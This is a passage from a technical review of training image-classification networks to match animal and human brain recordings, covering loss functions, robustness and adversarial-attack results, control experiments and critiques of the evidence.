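The matrix Σₓᵧ describes how the model's numbers vary with the neurons' responses, and Σₓₓ and Σᵧᵧ describe how each set varies within itself. A neuron that only adds noise can get a weight near zero. The method then finds further pairs of directions that add something new, up to a chosen number *C*.

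In the deep version, two small neural networks transform *x* and *y* before this step, so the shared directions can be non-linear. Training minimises

L = −(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρ_C) / C.

The gradient changes the small networks and the layers of the vision model that produced *x*. Pirlot and colleagues used ten pairs of directions, batches of 50 pictures, and recordings from three monkeys.

This flexibility makes the readout problem worse, because both sides now have adjustable networks. If the vision model scrambles its representation in a way the added network can undo, the loss stays the same. The loss also doesn't constrain anything outside the ten shared directions.

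Small batches also inflate the correlations. With 50 examples and ten numbers per example on each side, canonical correlation analysis finds correlations of about 0.4 on average even in pure noise, and the largest is close to 0.8. A high correlation on a training batch therefore doesn't show that the model and the brain have much in common. Researchers need to check the correlations on pictures they left out of training, with the directions fixed in advance.

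### Matching each stimulus to its recording

A contrastive loss turns brain alignment into a matching task. Given a brain response and a batch of pictures, the model has to make the right picture more similar to the response than the others are. A common form is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(s(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(uⱼ, vᵢ)/τ) ].

Here *u*ⱼ is a short list of numbers computed from the model's representation of picture *j*, *v*ᵢ is a list of the same length computed from the brain's response to picture *i*, and *s* is their cosine similarity. The constant τ controls how sharply the loss separates close matches. Mulrooney and Brockmeier used separate linear projections for pictures and brain responses, followed by a shared non-linear network. After training, they discarded the projections and the shared network and fitted ordinary linear encoding models to the vision model.

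Suppose the response to the wolf has a similarity of 0.8 with the wolf picture, 0.6 with the dog and 0.1 with the teapot. With τ = 0.1, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the wolf and dog values were swapped, the fraction would be 0.12 and the loss 2.13. The gradient acts mostly on the closest competitor. In the first case, it pushes the dog away about 150 times as hard as the teapot.

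That focus can work against the aim of copying the brain. If the brain responds to wolves and dogs in nearly the same way, the loss still treats the dog as a wrong answer, so training amplifies any difference between the two responses, including noise. Recordings of stories would make this worse, because brain images taken two seconds apart reflect much of the same speech. The loss also does little to constrain the size of the responses. Once the model can easily match every picture in the batch, it learns almost nothing more from that batch.

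Mulrooney and Brockmeier originally reported that their contrastive loss improved predictions in early visual areas, while training directly on the responses led to overfitting. In the later journal version, *Contrastive learning to fine-tune feature extraction models for the visual cortex*, Mulrooney, Li and Brockmeier (2026) found that the two approaches performed about equally well.

The two losses can also work together. *Achieving more human brain-like vision via human EEG representational alignment* (Lu, Wang and Golomb, 2024) trained a vision model to generate a person's EEG response to each picture, using squared error plus a contrastive term. The model became no more similar to human EEG than the original when squared error was left out. Without the contrastive term, the similarity to EEG still improved, but less of the gain carried over to fMRI recordings. Squared error seems to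 have produced most of the improvement here, and the contrastive term helped the model learn something less specific to EEG.

### Balancing the brain against the task

A model trained only to match a recording may get worse at its ordinary task. To prevent this, researchers often add the two losses together:

L = L_task + α L_neural.

The second term is called a neural regulariser because it penalises the model for departing from the recorded responses while it learns its task. Pirlot and colleagues wrote the same idea as λL_neural + (1 − λ)L_task, so λ = 0 gives ordinary task training and λ = 1 trains the model only on the brain recordings.

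The two losses usually need different data. Pirlot and colleagues, for example, had monkey recordings for one set of pictures and category labels for a different set. To combine the losses, Li and colleagues computed the task loss on a batch of labelled images and the similarity loss on a batch of image pairs from the mouse experiment, then used the sum to update the weights. This roughly doubled the training time. Gokce and colleagues alternated between batches of labelled images and batches of brain data. With either method, both losses change the layers they share, but only the task loss changes the layers that produce the final answer.

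The brain dataset is often much smaller, so the model is trained on it repeatedly. Pirlot and colleagues had recordings for 956 pictures and went through them 20 times for every pass through the labelled images. Over 100 passes, the model is shown each picture 2,000 times, which gives it many chances to memorise the responses.

If the weight on the neural loss is too low, the task gradient dominates and the neural loss has little effect. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a model with α = 2 performed hardly any better on noisy images than one with no neural loss, and the benefit grew as they raised α towards 32. If the weight is too high, fitting the recording reduces task performance. Pirlot and colleagues got the best accuracy from a small network at λ = 0.5. With the larger ResNet-50, weights of 0.01 and 0.1 helped slightly, but 0.25 gave worse results than ordinary training. The larger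 network also did best when they used the neural loss for only the first ten passes, whereas the small one benefited from it throughout.

The values of α and λ in different studies are not directly comparable, because they depend on the scale of each loss. Summing squared error over 30,000 voxels instead of averaging it makes the neural loss 30,000 times larger. Gokce and colleagues divided by the number of voxels to avoid this. Controls also need their own search for the best weight. In Pirlot and colleagues' study, the best λ was 0.5 for the real recordings but 0.75 for shuffled ones, so a comparison at a single value could have favoured one of them.

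Some researchers leave out the task loss and instead limit how the model's weights can change. Moussa and Toneva used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two small trained matrices to a weight matrix. For a 768 by 768 matrix, a rank-8 update trains 12,288 weights instead of 589,824. Moussa and Toneva found no benefit from higher ranks or from training the whole model. Gokce and colleagues combined LoRA with a task loss and kept about 70 percent of the alignment gain they got from updating all the weights. LoRA doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its abilities, though, since a small change to the weights can still greatly change what the model does.

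The table compares the four kinds of loss. A task loss or LoRA can restrict some of the freedom described in the last column, but neither makes the model more like the brain.

| Loss | Data needed | Effect of noise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Paired stimuli and responses, enough to fit a readout for every voxel | Averages out with enough data, but outliers can dominate squared error | Anything the readout ignores or can undo; with correlation, also the overall strength of the response |
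| Similarity matching | Responses from the same neurons or voxels to many stimuli; no readout | Pulls similarities towards zero, so repeats or noise removal matter | Rotations and overall scale; with cosines, also the strength of each response |
| Deep canonical correlation | Paired stimuli and responses, in batches large enough to estimate correlations | Can ignore noisy neurons, but finds chance correlations in small batches | Everything outside the shared directions, and any change the added networks can undo |
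| Contrastive | Paired stimuli and responses, with clearly different stimuli in each batch | Can exaggerate random differences between similar responses | The size of responses, and anything not needed to tell the batch apart |

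## Vision models trained on animal recordings

A change to an image that is too small for people to see can make an image classifier mislabel it, and noise that hardly bothers people can sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy. Animals' visual systems handle these changes better, so researchers have trained classifiers on recordings from mice and monkeys, hoping to transfer some of that robustness. Most of this work dates from before 2025 and used small networks and small images. The classifiers became more robust, but far less than ordinary defences can make them, and at least some of the improvement doesn't require brain recordings.

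Robustness here can mean withstanding either corruption or adversarial attacks. In a corruption test, researchers add noise, blur or artificial fog to the pictures without tailoring the changes to the model. In an adversarial attack, they search for a small change that fools one particular model. Adversarial attacks are much harder to withstand. The L∞ size of an attack is the largest change to any pixel, and its L₂ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If black is 0 and white is 1, the smallest possible change to a pixel in an ordinary image file is one shade of grey, which is 1/255, or about 0.004.

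### Noise, blur and small attacks

Li and colleagues recorded activity in the visual cortex of mice while showing them photographs for half a second each. They then trained a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, to sort the small pictures of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten categories while also matching how similar the mice's brain responses were to different photographs. Under the heaviest noise tested, this network classified about 50 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with about 20 percent for one with ordinary training. On clean pictures, it was only slightly less accurate than the ordinary network.

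The improvement depended on the predictive model that the researchers used to remove noise, since similarities calculated directly from the recordings helped less. Besides the pictures, that model received the mouse's pupil size, eye position and running speed, which helped it separate the response to the picture from the effects of movement. The classifier therefore learned from a model of the mouse's responses, and how that model processes pictures may have affected what the classifier was trained to match.

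The adversarial test took 1,000 pictures and searched for the smallest change to each that would alter the classifier's answer. The table gives the median size of that change, so higher values mean a more robust classifier.

| Added training target | Median L∞ size | Median L₂ size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Similarities from VGG, a pretrained vision network | 0.0028 | 0.11 |
| Shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 | 0.11 |
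| Mouse similarities | 0.0034 | 0.13 |

The mouse similarities raised the L∞ figure by 36 percent to 0.0034, which is still less than one shade of grey. An attacker who could change every pixel by one shade could therefore fool this classifier on more than half of the pictures. Shuffled similarities produced about half as much improvement on both measures.

Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, used monkeys instead of mice and tested a wider range of corruptions. They recorded 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision, while two awake macaques looked at about 24,000 greyscale photographs. Like Li's group, they first fitted a network to the recordings. They used it to predict V1 responses to all 100,000 training pictures in Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 categories. They then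 trained a larger network, VGG-19, to classify those pictures and match the predicted responses at the same time. The two tasks shared only the network's early layers, and its training included no corrupted pictures.

The researchers tested the model on 14 kinds of image corruption, each at five strengths. For each kind, they divided the model's accuracy by an ordinary network's. They then averaged the 14 ratios, so the ordinary network scores 100 percent.

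| Training | Robustness score | Accuracy on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 100% | 49.3% |
| With predicted V1 responses | 118% | 46.3% |
| With shuffled V1 responses | 98% | 44.7% |

The robustness score is based on the ratio of the two networks' accuracies, so a score of 118 percent can reflect a gain of only a few percentage points. If the ordinary network classified 10 percent of some badly corrupted pictures correctly and the monkey-trained one 12 percent, the score for those pictures would be 120 percent. The monkey-trained network did better on nine of the 14 corruptions, mainly noise, blur and digital distortions, but showed no advantage on weather effects. It was also three percentage points less accurate on clean pictures, and Gokce and colleagues again found a loss of accuracy in 2026. When Safarani and colleagues trained on the real responses instead of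 predicted ones, the robustness score was only 109 percent. They attribute the difference partly to noise in the recordings and partly to the smaller number of pictures.

Another of their experiments shows that this kind of training can also transfer robustness from one artificial network to another. They trained the early layers of a teacher network on corrupted pictures, added a readout that predicted V1 responses from those layers, and used the predictions to train a new network that had seen only clean pictures. The new network came close to its teacher's robustness on most corruptions and kept its accuracy on clean pictures, at 49.6 percent. In this experiment, the teacher network's predictions were a better source of robust targets than the monkey recordings.

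### Accuracy and the kind of mistakes

Federer, Zylberberg and colleagues (2019), in *Improved object recognition using neural networks*, asked whether recordings could make a classifier more accurate on ordinary pictures. They used published recordings of 392 V1 neurons from three anaesthetised monkeys, each shown 270 natural images. They trained CORnet-Z, a small network with four stages named after areas of the primate visual system, to classify pictures from CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. They trained its first stage to match the monkeys' similarity matrix for only the first 10 of 100 passes through the data. Accuracy improved modestly, and this held across 10 random starting points and with a larger network.

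Pirlot and colleagues used recordings from the same experiment and the same small network, but got a larger improvement with their method of finding shared directions. Accuracy rose from 47.4 to 52.3 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for the best of Federer's networks. On the stronger ResNet-50, it rose only from 68.1 to 68.6 percent. The small network with ordinary training also stopped improving after about 40 passes through the training data, while the versions trained on recordings kept improving. This suggests that the recordings helped mainly by reducing overfitting, which many other methods can also do.

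Neither result is much evidence of whether the classifier sees as an animal does. Its errors are a better test. CIFAR-100 sorts its categories into 20 groups, such as small mammals, so mistaking a mouse for a hamster is an error within the right group. In Federer's experiment, the share of errors within the right group rose from 22.8 to 23.9 percent. Pirlot and colleagues report how often the classifier chose the right group, which rose from 59 to 64.5 percent. Combined with the accuracy on individual categories, this implies that the share of errors within the right group rose from about 22 to 26 percent. The mistakes became slightly more sensible, but the dataset's creators chose the groups, so this is only an indirect measure of how human-like the errors are.

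*Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (Dapello, Kar and colleagues, 2023) compared models with people image by image. The researchers used electrodes to record from six macaques' inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system whose activity predicts very well which objects a primate will recognise. They used these recordings to fine-tune a network's late layers to resemble IT while preserving its accuracy at recognising objects. By varying the training, they produced models that resembled IT to different degrees, and they checked this resemblance on monkeys whose recordings they had left out of the training.

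The more closely a model matched IT, the more its pattern of errors resembled that of humans and the more robust it was to adversarial attacks. Tests on other monkeys make it unlikely that the models had just fitted the quirks of a few animals. The improvements also carried over to pictures with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the training recordings. The models therefore seem to have learned something tied to the objects the monkeys saw, rather than a generally more robust way of seeing.

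Federer and colleagues had also tried recordings from IT and from V4, an intermediate visual area, and their classifier became less accurate. They suggest possible reasons, including poorly chosen settings and recordings from neurons that weren't useful for the task. Their result doesn't contradict that of Dapello's group, which used different recordings and training methods, but the two together show that late-stage recordings don't always help.

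### What shuffled recordings can do

Federer and colleagues shuffled each neuron's responses across pictures to test whether the content of the recordings mattered. Networks trained on the shuffled data were almost as accurate as those trained on the real recordings, and in both cases 23.9 percent of errors fell within the right group. Training on random numbers with the same mean and variance as the V1 data gave 23.7 percent. Random numbers with a much higher mean gave 22.6 percent, slightly below the 22.8 percent of ordinary training.

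The similarity formula suggests why the mean matters. Federer's group used cosine similarity without subtracting the average response first. For two long lists of random numbers with mean μ and standard deviation σ, that similarity is about

μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With the monkey data's mean of 0.495 and standard deviation of 0.582, the target similarity is 0.42 for every pair of different pictures. With the higher mean of 5, it is 0.99. The first target trains the network to keep all pictures moderately distinct, and the second trains it to treat them as nearly identical. Neither target contains information about the pictures' content, but keeping pictures distinct helps a classifier. Consistent with this, training on real V1 similarities made the first stage's responses vary more from picture to picture. This variety can't be the whole explanation, because when Federer's group gave the V1 target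 more weight, the responses varied even more but accuracy fell.

Pirlot's group repeated the shuffling with their own method. After they chose the best weight for each, the networks trained on real and shuffled recordings differed in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The content of the recordings therefore had very little effect on accuracy, although the networks trained on real recordings were slightly more accurate in both studies.

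For robustness, real recordings helped more than shuffled ones. In Safarani's experiment, shuffled responses gave no benefit on corrupted pictures, and in Li's they gave about half of the benefit under adversarial attack. Pirlot's group attacked their networks with the fast gradient sign method, which calculates how each pixel affects the loss and shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction that increases it. The network trained on real recordings withstood moderate attacks better than the one trained on shuffled data. Under stronger attacks, the network trained on shuffled data did worse than the ordinary network, while the one trained on real recordings still did slightly better.

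However, Pirlot's group suspect that the shuffled targets damaged the network. Their results with random data support this. Under the strongest attacks, the network trained on random numbers did better than the one trained on shuffled recordings, and eventually better than the one trained on real recordings too. Damage from the shuffling may therefore explain part of the gap between real and shuffled data.

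Even when shuffling removes the whole benefit, as in Safarani's experiment, some other description of the pictures might help the model as much as the recordings do.

### The same robustness from pixels

In *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024) measured how similar two pictures are by comparing their pixels directly. These similarities correlated at 0.83 with the mouse similarities that Li's group had used as a target. Some resemblance is expected because V1 neurons respond to simple features such as oriented bars, but the correlation means that most of the structure in the mouse target was already available in the image files.

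Training on the raw pixel similarities helped against random noise and one kind of adversarial attack, but not against attacks designed on another network. The researchers then simplified the target by setting the similarity to nearly 1 for pairs of pictures with a pixel similarity above 0.8, nearly −1 for pairs below −0.8, and 0 for the rest. A network trained this way learns to give near-copies of a picture the same representation and most other pictures different ones. It matched the robustness of the mouse-trained network on noise and on the Boundary Attack, which starts from a heavily altered picture that fools the network and gradually moves it back towards the original. Even 100 pictures gave some benefit.

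This result leaves little reason to think that the robustness gained in the mouse experiment required brain recordings. For comparison, Attias and colleagues also refitted models of the mouse neurons using the original study's code and data, and the mouse similarities again improved robustness to noise.

The improvement may come from ignoring fine detail. Any picture combines broad patterns, such as the shape of a dog against grass, with fine ones, such as the texture of its fur. Random noise mostly disturbs the fine patterns. The smallest changes that fooled the pixel-trained network contained relatively more broad patterns than those that fooled an ordinary network, which suggests that the pixel-trained network relied less on fine detail. It also improved most on corruptions that affect fine detail. In 2023, Li and co-authors reported the same tendency in networks trained on mouse data.

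Safarani's group found signs that their monkey-trained network had learned more than to filter out fine detail. They reconstructed noisy pictures from the network's internal activity under a strict limit on total contrast, so the reconstructions could keep only what the network was most sensitive to. These reconstructions brought out edges and the outlines of objects and suppressed the noisy background. When the researchers gave the original noisy picture the same mix of broad and fine patterns as the reconstruction, more of the background noise remained and the edges stood out less. They caution that they found only a correlation between the network's focus on prominent objects and its robustness.

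Attias's group compared their method only with the mouse target. Pixel similarity is a less plausible substitute for IT, whose responses to objects depend much less on individual pixels. A suitable control for Dapello's result would be to train the same network to match the late layers of another vision model, or human judgments of which objects look alike. If either target produced equally human-like errors, IT recordings would be one of several ways to give the network information about objects.

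### Adversarial training and stronger attacks

The standard defence against attacks is adversarial training, in which researchers attack the network during training and teach it to answer correctly anyway. Li's group reported that the best such defence at the time withstood L∞ changes of 0.029 (about seven shades of grey), over eight times the 0.0034 (less than one shade) that their mouse-trained network could withstand. Attias's group also tested their network on severely corrupted pictures and found that it did worse than three models built for robustness.

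Adversarial training takes much more computing power, and a network trained to resist L∞ attacks can be more fragile under other measures. Li's group did not train against any particular attack, yet their network improved on several measures. They suggested combining the two approaches, which makes sense if recordings add something that adversarial training does not provide. Showing that they do would require comparing the combination with adversarial training alone, at the same attack strength and clean accuracy.

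Weak attacks can also make a network look more robust than it is. An attacker usually follows the gradient, and if the gradient is uninformative, the attack may fail even though a small change to the image would fool the network. Li's group therefore ran further attacks after submitting their paper, measuring the size of the change in four ways. The mouse-trained network still did better than the ordinary one on most of these measures. The results for the fourth, the number of altered pixels, are unclear because the paper reports no difference between the networks in its text but an improvement in the figure's caption.

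A later test by Attias's group narrowed the claim. The test used SimBA, an attack that slightly changes one pixel or wave pattern at a time and keeps each change that makes the network less confident of the right answer. Neither the mouse-trained network nor the pixel-trained one was more robust to it than an ordinary network. SimBA doesn't use the network's gradient, so this result is hard to dismiss as a technical problem with the attack.

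The monkey V1 studies used easier tests. Safarani's group ran no adversarial attacks, and Pirlot's group used only the single-step method, which is much weaker than attacks that repeatedly adjust the picture. Their networks may well be more robust than ordinary ones, but these experiments don't measure by how much. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared finished models and found that only certain measures of similarity to brains or human behaviour indicate which models are robust, so a higher alignment score after training on recordings is not enough to infer robustness.

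### Are the neurons themselves robust?

The case for copying neurons assumes that small changes to a picture affect neurons less than they affect artificial units. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested this in a monkey's visual cortex in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*. They recorded from 21 sites in IT, each measuring activity near one electrode, and looked for small changes to pictures that would disrupt the responses. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a real neuron's response, so they fitted an artificial network to the sites and used its gradients to design the changes. They showed the altered pictures to the monkey, used the new responses to improve the network, and repeated the process over six days.

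To compare the monkey's IT sites with units near the output of artificial networks, the researchers divided each site's or unit's change in response by how much its response normally varied from one picture to another. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 changed by more than ten times their normal variation on average. The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive, and units in adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the IT sites. The comparison even favours the monkey, because the researchers attacked the artificial units with full knowledge of the network but had only an approximate model of the neurons. As that model improved, the effect of the smallest attacks on the monkey's neurons grew 2.7-fold.

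Some of these attacks were practically invisible. When the change had an L₂ size of 1, people asked whether two pictures were identical were right 51 percent of the time (guessing would give 50 percent). For comparison, turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of size 1.73. One site normally responded weakly to dogs, but a change of size 2.5 made it respond to a picture of a dog as strongly as it did to its preferred category. At size 10, altered pictures from unpreferred categories made the sites fire 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred categories.

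Guo and colleagues called it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems robust while its neurons are easily disturbed. They suggested that either primates are easier to fool than people think, or the brain corrects the errors by combining signals from many neurons in IT or in a later area.

In *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) replied that there is no paradox unless a few IT neurons determine which object the animal sees. A system can be more or less robust than its individual parts. For example, if a decision depends on the average of 1,000 neurons, an attack that moves only one of them by a standard deviation shifts the average by a thousandth of that amount. Guo's group designed each attack for a single site, so their results can't show whether an attack on the whole population would change what the monkey sees. The reply also rests on the untested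 assumption that the altered pictures did not fool the monkey. The animal only had to keep its gaze steady, so the experiment did not record what it recognised.

An ordinary network has room to improve by imitating IT, because its units are much more sensitive than IT neurons. This fits Dapello's finding that a closer match to IT went with greater robustness. But adversarially trained units are already as stable as individual IT sites, so copying that stability is unlikely to improve on adversarial training. If animals owe their robustness to the way many neurons work together, recordings of a hundred or so neurons may not contain the information a model needs. Lonnqvist and colleagues call for much larger recordings for this reason, and also for more tests that compare the behavior of models and animals.

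## Vision models trained on human recordings

Because implanted electrodes require surgery, most human data for training vision models comes from EEG, MEG or fMRI. These recordings are noisier than those from animals. In an EEG dataset that several studies use, ten people viewed photographs for a tenth of a second each. They saw each training photograph four times and each test photograph 80 times. After averaging over repeats, the noise variance is therefore about 20 times as high in a training response as in a test response.

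Human recordings give researchers much broader data. The EEG training set has 16,540 photographs of 1,654 kinds of object, compared with the 270 images in Federer's monkey recordings. An fMRI scan also records all of a person's visual areas at once, so researchers can compare early and late areas in the same brain, using the same pictures.

People also know what the objects are. Lu and Wang (2025) point out in *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment* that people learn about food through taste, smell, movement and language as well as sight. Training on brain recordings might give some of that knowledge to a network that has otherwise been trained only on labelled photographs. But researchers can also ask people which objects seem alike, which is much cheaper than scanning their brains.

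### Small gains from EEG

In *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models*, Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2024) used the shared EEG dataset to train ResNet-50 networks to name the object in a picture and predict a person's EEG response to it. (The lead author is not the Guo of the monkey study.) The EEG target for each picture consisted of readings from 17 electrodes over the back of the head at 100 time points, or 1,700 numbers. Twenty of those time points came before the picture appeared, so a fifth of the target could not contain any information about it.

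The researchers tried 24 designs for the part of the network that predicts EEG. They trained each design separately for ten people, with three random starts per person, for a total of 720 networks. They attacked the networks with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes a picture in many small steps while keeping the total change within a limit, and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. The table shows three of the designs. Each value is the gain in accuracy under attack over an ordinary ResNet-50, in percentage points, averaged over people, random starts and a range of attack strengths.

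| Blocks of the network used to predict EEG | L₂ PGD | L∞ PGD | L₂ Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last block only | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| All four blocks | 5.0 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| Last two blocks | 8.0 | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Many of the attacks were weak. Seven of the ten L∞ attack strengths in the average were 0.001 or less, which is at most about a quarter of one grey level.

Networks that predicted the EEG better also tended to gain more robustness, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61. The correlation was strongest for the response about a tenth of a second after the picture appeared. However, the researchers chose the time window that gave the highest correlation, and the design of the network may have affected both EEG prediction and robustness gains. One design predicted EEG better than the one in the table's last row (a correlation of 0.309 against 0.296) but gained only 5.3 points under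 L₂ PGD.

As controls, Guo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled EEG and on random numbers. These targets also made the networks somewhat more robust, but real EEG helped most, much as in Li's experiment with mice. Guo's team asks which statistical properties of the signal produce the gain that remains after shuffling, and whether engineers could use them without recording anyone.

The electrodes at the back of the head, over early visual cortex, were the easiest to predict. But a network's robustness was more closely related to how well it predicted the electrodes slightly further forward, so the researchers suspected that later stages of vision contribute more. EEG's spatial resolution is too low to test this well.

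### Which brain area to copy

With fMRI, researchers can choose the brain area directly. Shao, Ma and colleagues compared seven areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital area (TO), in *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024). Their main data came from one participant in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had seen 9,841 different pictures, most of them three times. For each area, they trained a network to predict the participant's responses, then used its predictions as targets for a ResNet-18 that was learning to recognise 50 object categories.

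All seven brain-trained networks kept more of their accuracy under PGD attack than networks trained without brain data. Training on data from V1 and V2 helped least, followed by V4, then three later areas, and TO helped most. The ranking was the same under four other attacks. It also held on the low-resolution pictures of CIFAR-100, though with smaller gains, and when the researchers froze the networks and trained a system to write captions from their output. Data from three other people produced a similar ranking.

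A network trained on predicted responses to the wrong pictures, or on the output of an untrained predictor, was about as easy to fool as an ordinary network. This differs from the EEG result, possibly because of how the data were shuffled. Shao and colleagues seem to have drawn a new wrong picture each time, in which case a network can do no better than predict the average response. If the shuffling is fixed, each picture keeps the same wrong target, which a network can learn.

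The gain also doesn't seem to come from ordinary smoothing. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make a network's output change more gradually. The researchers compared weight-decay networks with the brain-trained ones on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a llama with the surface of broccoli. The brain-trained networks, especially those trained on later areas, classified the pictures by shape more often. Attacks designed on another network also fooled them less often than weight-decay networks of similar smoothness.

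The ranking of areas may not reflect how they represent objects. TO had the highest noise ceiling and the most predictable responses, so it may have ranked first because its data was cleaner. TO is also known for responding to motion, so its top rank is surprising for still photographs. Researchers could test whether cleaner data explains the ranking by adding noise to the TO responses until they were as unreliable as those from V1. Another useful control would replace the predicted brain responses with the activity of a network trained only on object labels, since Safarani's group showed that one artificial network can transfer its robustness to another.

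The same lab later tested whether brain-trained networks are more robust because they ignore fine detail, an explanation that fits the mouse results. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured detail in cycles per image, the number of pairs of light and dark stripes that fit across a picture. They inferred which patterns a network relied on from the ones an attack changed most. Across the brain-trained and control networks, robustness correlated at 0.98 with reliance on patterns of 28 to 56 cycles, a range that matters greatly for human recognition, and at 0.87 with reliance on very coarse patterns, below 3.5 cycles.

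They then trained new networks without brain data and scrambled everything outside a chosen range in 30 or 50 percent of the training pictures. This shifted what the networks relied on, but those pushed towards 28 to 56 cycles became less robust than ordinary ones, despite the 0.98 correlation. Pushing networks towards coarse patterns helped slightly at best, even though it changed their reliance much more than brain training had. Scrambling pictures is crude and may have affected the networks in other ways, but the result is a reason for caution about the weaker correlation between EEG prediction and robustness.

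The researchers now suspect that robustness comes from representing members of the same category close together and keeping different categories easy to separate. They report that training a network on only the coarse geometry of human brain responses reproduced the pattern of robustness gains. If that is right, much of the detail in a recording is unnecessary, and a cheaper source of the same coarse structure might work as well.

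### From EEG to fMRI and back

Lu and colleagues were more interested in whether a network trained on one kind of brain recording would also match another kind. They started with CORnet-S, a four-stage network from the same family as Federer's CORnet-Z. They trained ten copies, called ReAlnets, each on one person's EEG from the first 200 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The added prediction module used all four stages, so they didn't have to match each stage to a part of the brain.

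The test used 200 pictures of objects from categories that were not in the training data. Each ReAlnet's similarity to the person whose EEG it was trained on was up to 40 percent higher than the original network's. Each ReAlnet matched that person's EEG better than other people's, but it generally also matched other people's EEG better than the original network did.

The ReAlnets also matched fMRI recordings from three other people better than the original network did in most of the brain areas tested. The ReAlnets that improved most on EEG also improved most on fMRI, with a correlation of 0.92. Because EEG and fMRI have different sources of noise, and the two experiments used different people and pictures, this is good evidence that the networks learned something about human vision and not just the quirks of EEG. Networks trained on EEG from the wrong pictures, or on EEG scrambled in time,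 showed no significant improvement on EEG and matched fMRI worse than the original. The content of the recordings was therefore essential for making the networks more similar to the brain, though not for making them more robust.

Lu and Wang then trained three copies of CORnet-S on fMRI from three people who had each seen 1,200 pictures five times. These networks matched fMRI from five other people and EEG from ten others better than the original CORnet-S did, with some exceptions in later visual areas. They also did better than a control network trained on the same pictures without brain data.

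The benefits beyond brain similarity are much less clear. On average across two tests, the EEG-trained networks behaved more like people in which objects they recognised and which mistakes they made. But only one of the four weights the researchers tried for the brain loss produced a significant improvement. The average improvement was not significant when they repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, and a CORnet-S trained on all ten people's EEG together did slightly worse than the original. The fMRI-trained networks behaved no more like people than the original network.

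Both kinds of network were also less accurate at recognising objects than the original CORnet-S. Accuracy fell by about as much when the researchers trained on the same pictures without the brain data, so the brain data probably did not cause the drop. Many of those pictures had no suitable category label, so the researchers used the original network's predictions as labels.

Some evidence suggests that the networks picked up human knowledge about objects. Both the EEG-trained and the fMRI-trained networks distinguished pictures more strongly by how food-related or electronic the objects were. In the EEG-trained networks, the food effect weakened but remained after Lu and colleagues removed every food picture from the training data. However, training on EEG scrambled in time also strengthened some of these distinctions, so knowledge carried by the brain responses can't fully explain them.

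### Rooms without their telltale objects

A classifier may label a room a kitchen because there is food on the table, and mislabel it when the food is gone. In *Play the (Mis)Match*, Lin, Lee and Kuo (2026) tested whether fMRI could make a classifier depend less on such telltale objects. They used recordings of four people looking at bedrooms, bathrooms, living rooms and kitchens. To test this, they collected some pictures with the usual objects and others with those objects removed. They then fine-tuned networks to match the activity of voxels that respond little to the telltale objects.

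For a ResNet, this reduced the difference in accuracy between the two sets of pictures by 24 percent. For example, if removing the objects had lowered the network's accuracy by 20 percentage points before, it would now lower it by about 15. A method that highlights which parts of a picture influence the answer also showed that the network relied less on single objects and more on the layout of the room.

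The researchers call the study a proof of concept. It covered four people and four types of room, so it can show that the approach is worth testing further, but not how well it would work on other scenes or with other people's recordings. The gap is also an incomplete measure, because it shrinks whether the network gets better at rooms without the objects or worse at rooms with them.

The choice of voxels may matter as much as the brain data. Nobody had to mark the telltale objects in the training pictures, but the researchers selected voxels already known to be less sensitive to them. Researchers could instead train a network to respond the same way to a kitchen with and without food. That requires edited pictures but no scanner, so it would be a good comparison for a larger study.

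### Asking people instead

Researchers can collect people's judgements of similarity with an odd-one-out test, in which a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Earlier work used many such choices to identify 66 properties, such as "metallic" or "wood-related", that predict which objects people consider alike. In *Shifting Attention to You*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text, to score objects on these properties.

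On 48 objects left out of the training, the correlation between the model's similarity scores and people's judgements rose from 0.32 to 0.78. Its score on a separate benchmark of about 20,000 picture triplets rose from 0.81 to 0.88. The model's internal activity also became more similar to MEG recordings, although its training used no brain data.

The researchers then trained a second model, CLIP-HBA-MEG, on averaged MEG data from three people. For each moment after a picture appears, the model combines the layers of CLIP's vision network in different proportions. Training matches the resulting similarities to those in the MEG signal at that moment. The researchers kept the text part of the model as it was after training on human judgements. The new model's match to human judgements peaked at 0.65, about 600 milliseconds after the picture appeared. That is far better than the original CLIP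 but worse than the model trained on judgements alone.

This nearly direct comparison of the two signals is unfair because the test measured agreement with human judgements, which favours the model trained on them. The MEG model also inherited its text part from that training, so MEG alone did not produce the 0.65. A fairer experiment would train two copies of the same network, one on each signal, and compare them on something neither was trained on, such as robustness or counting.

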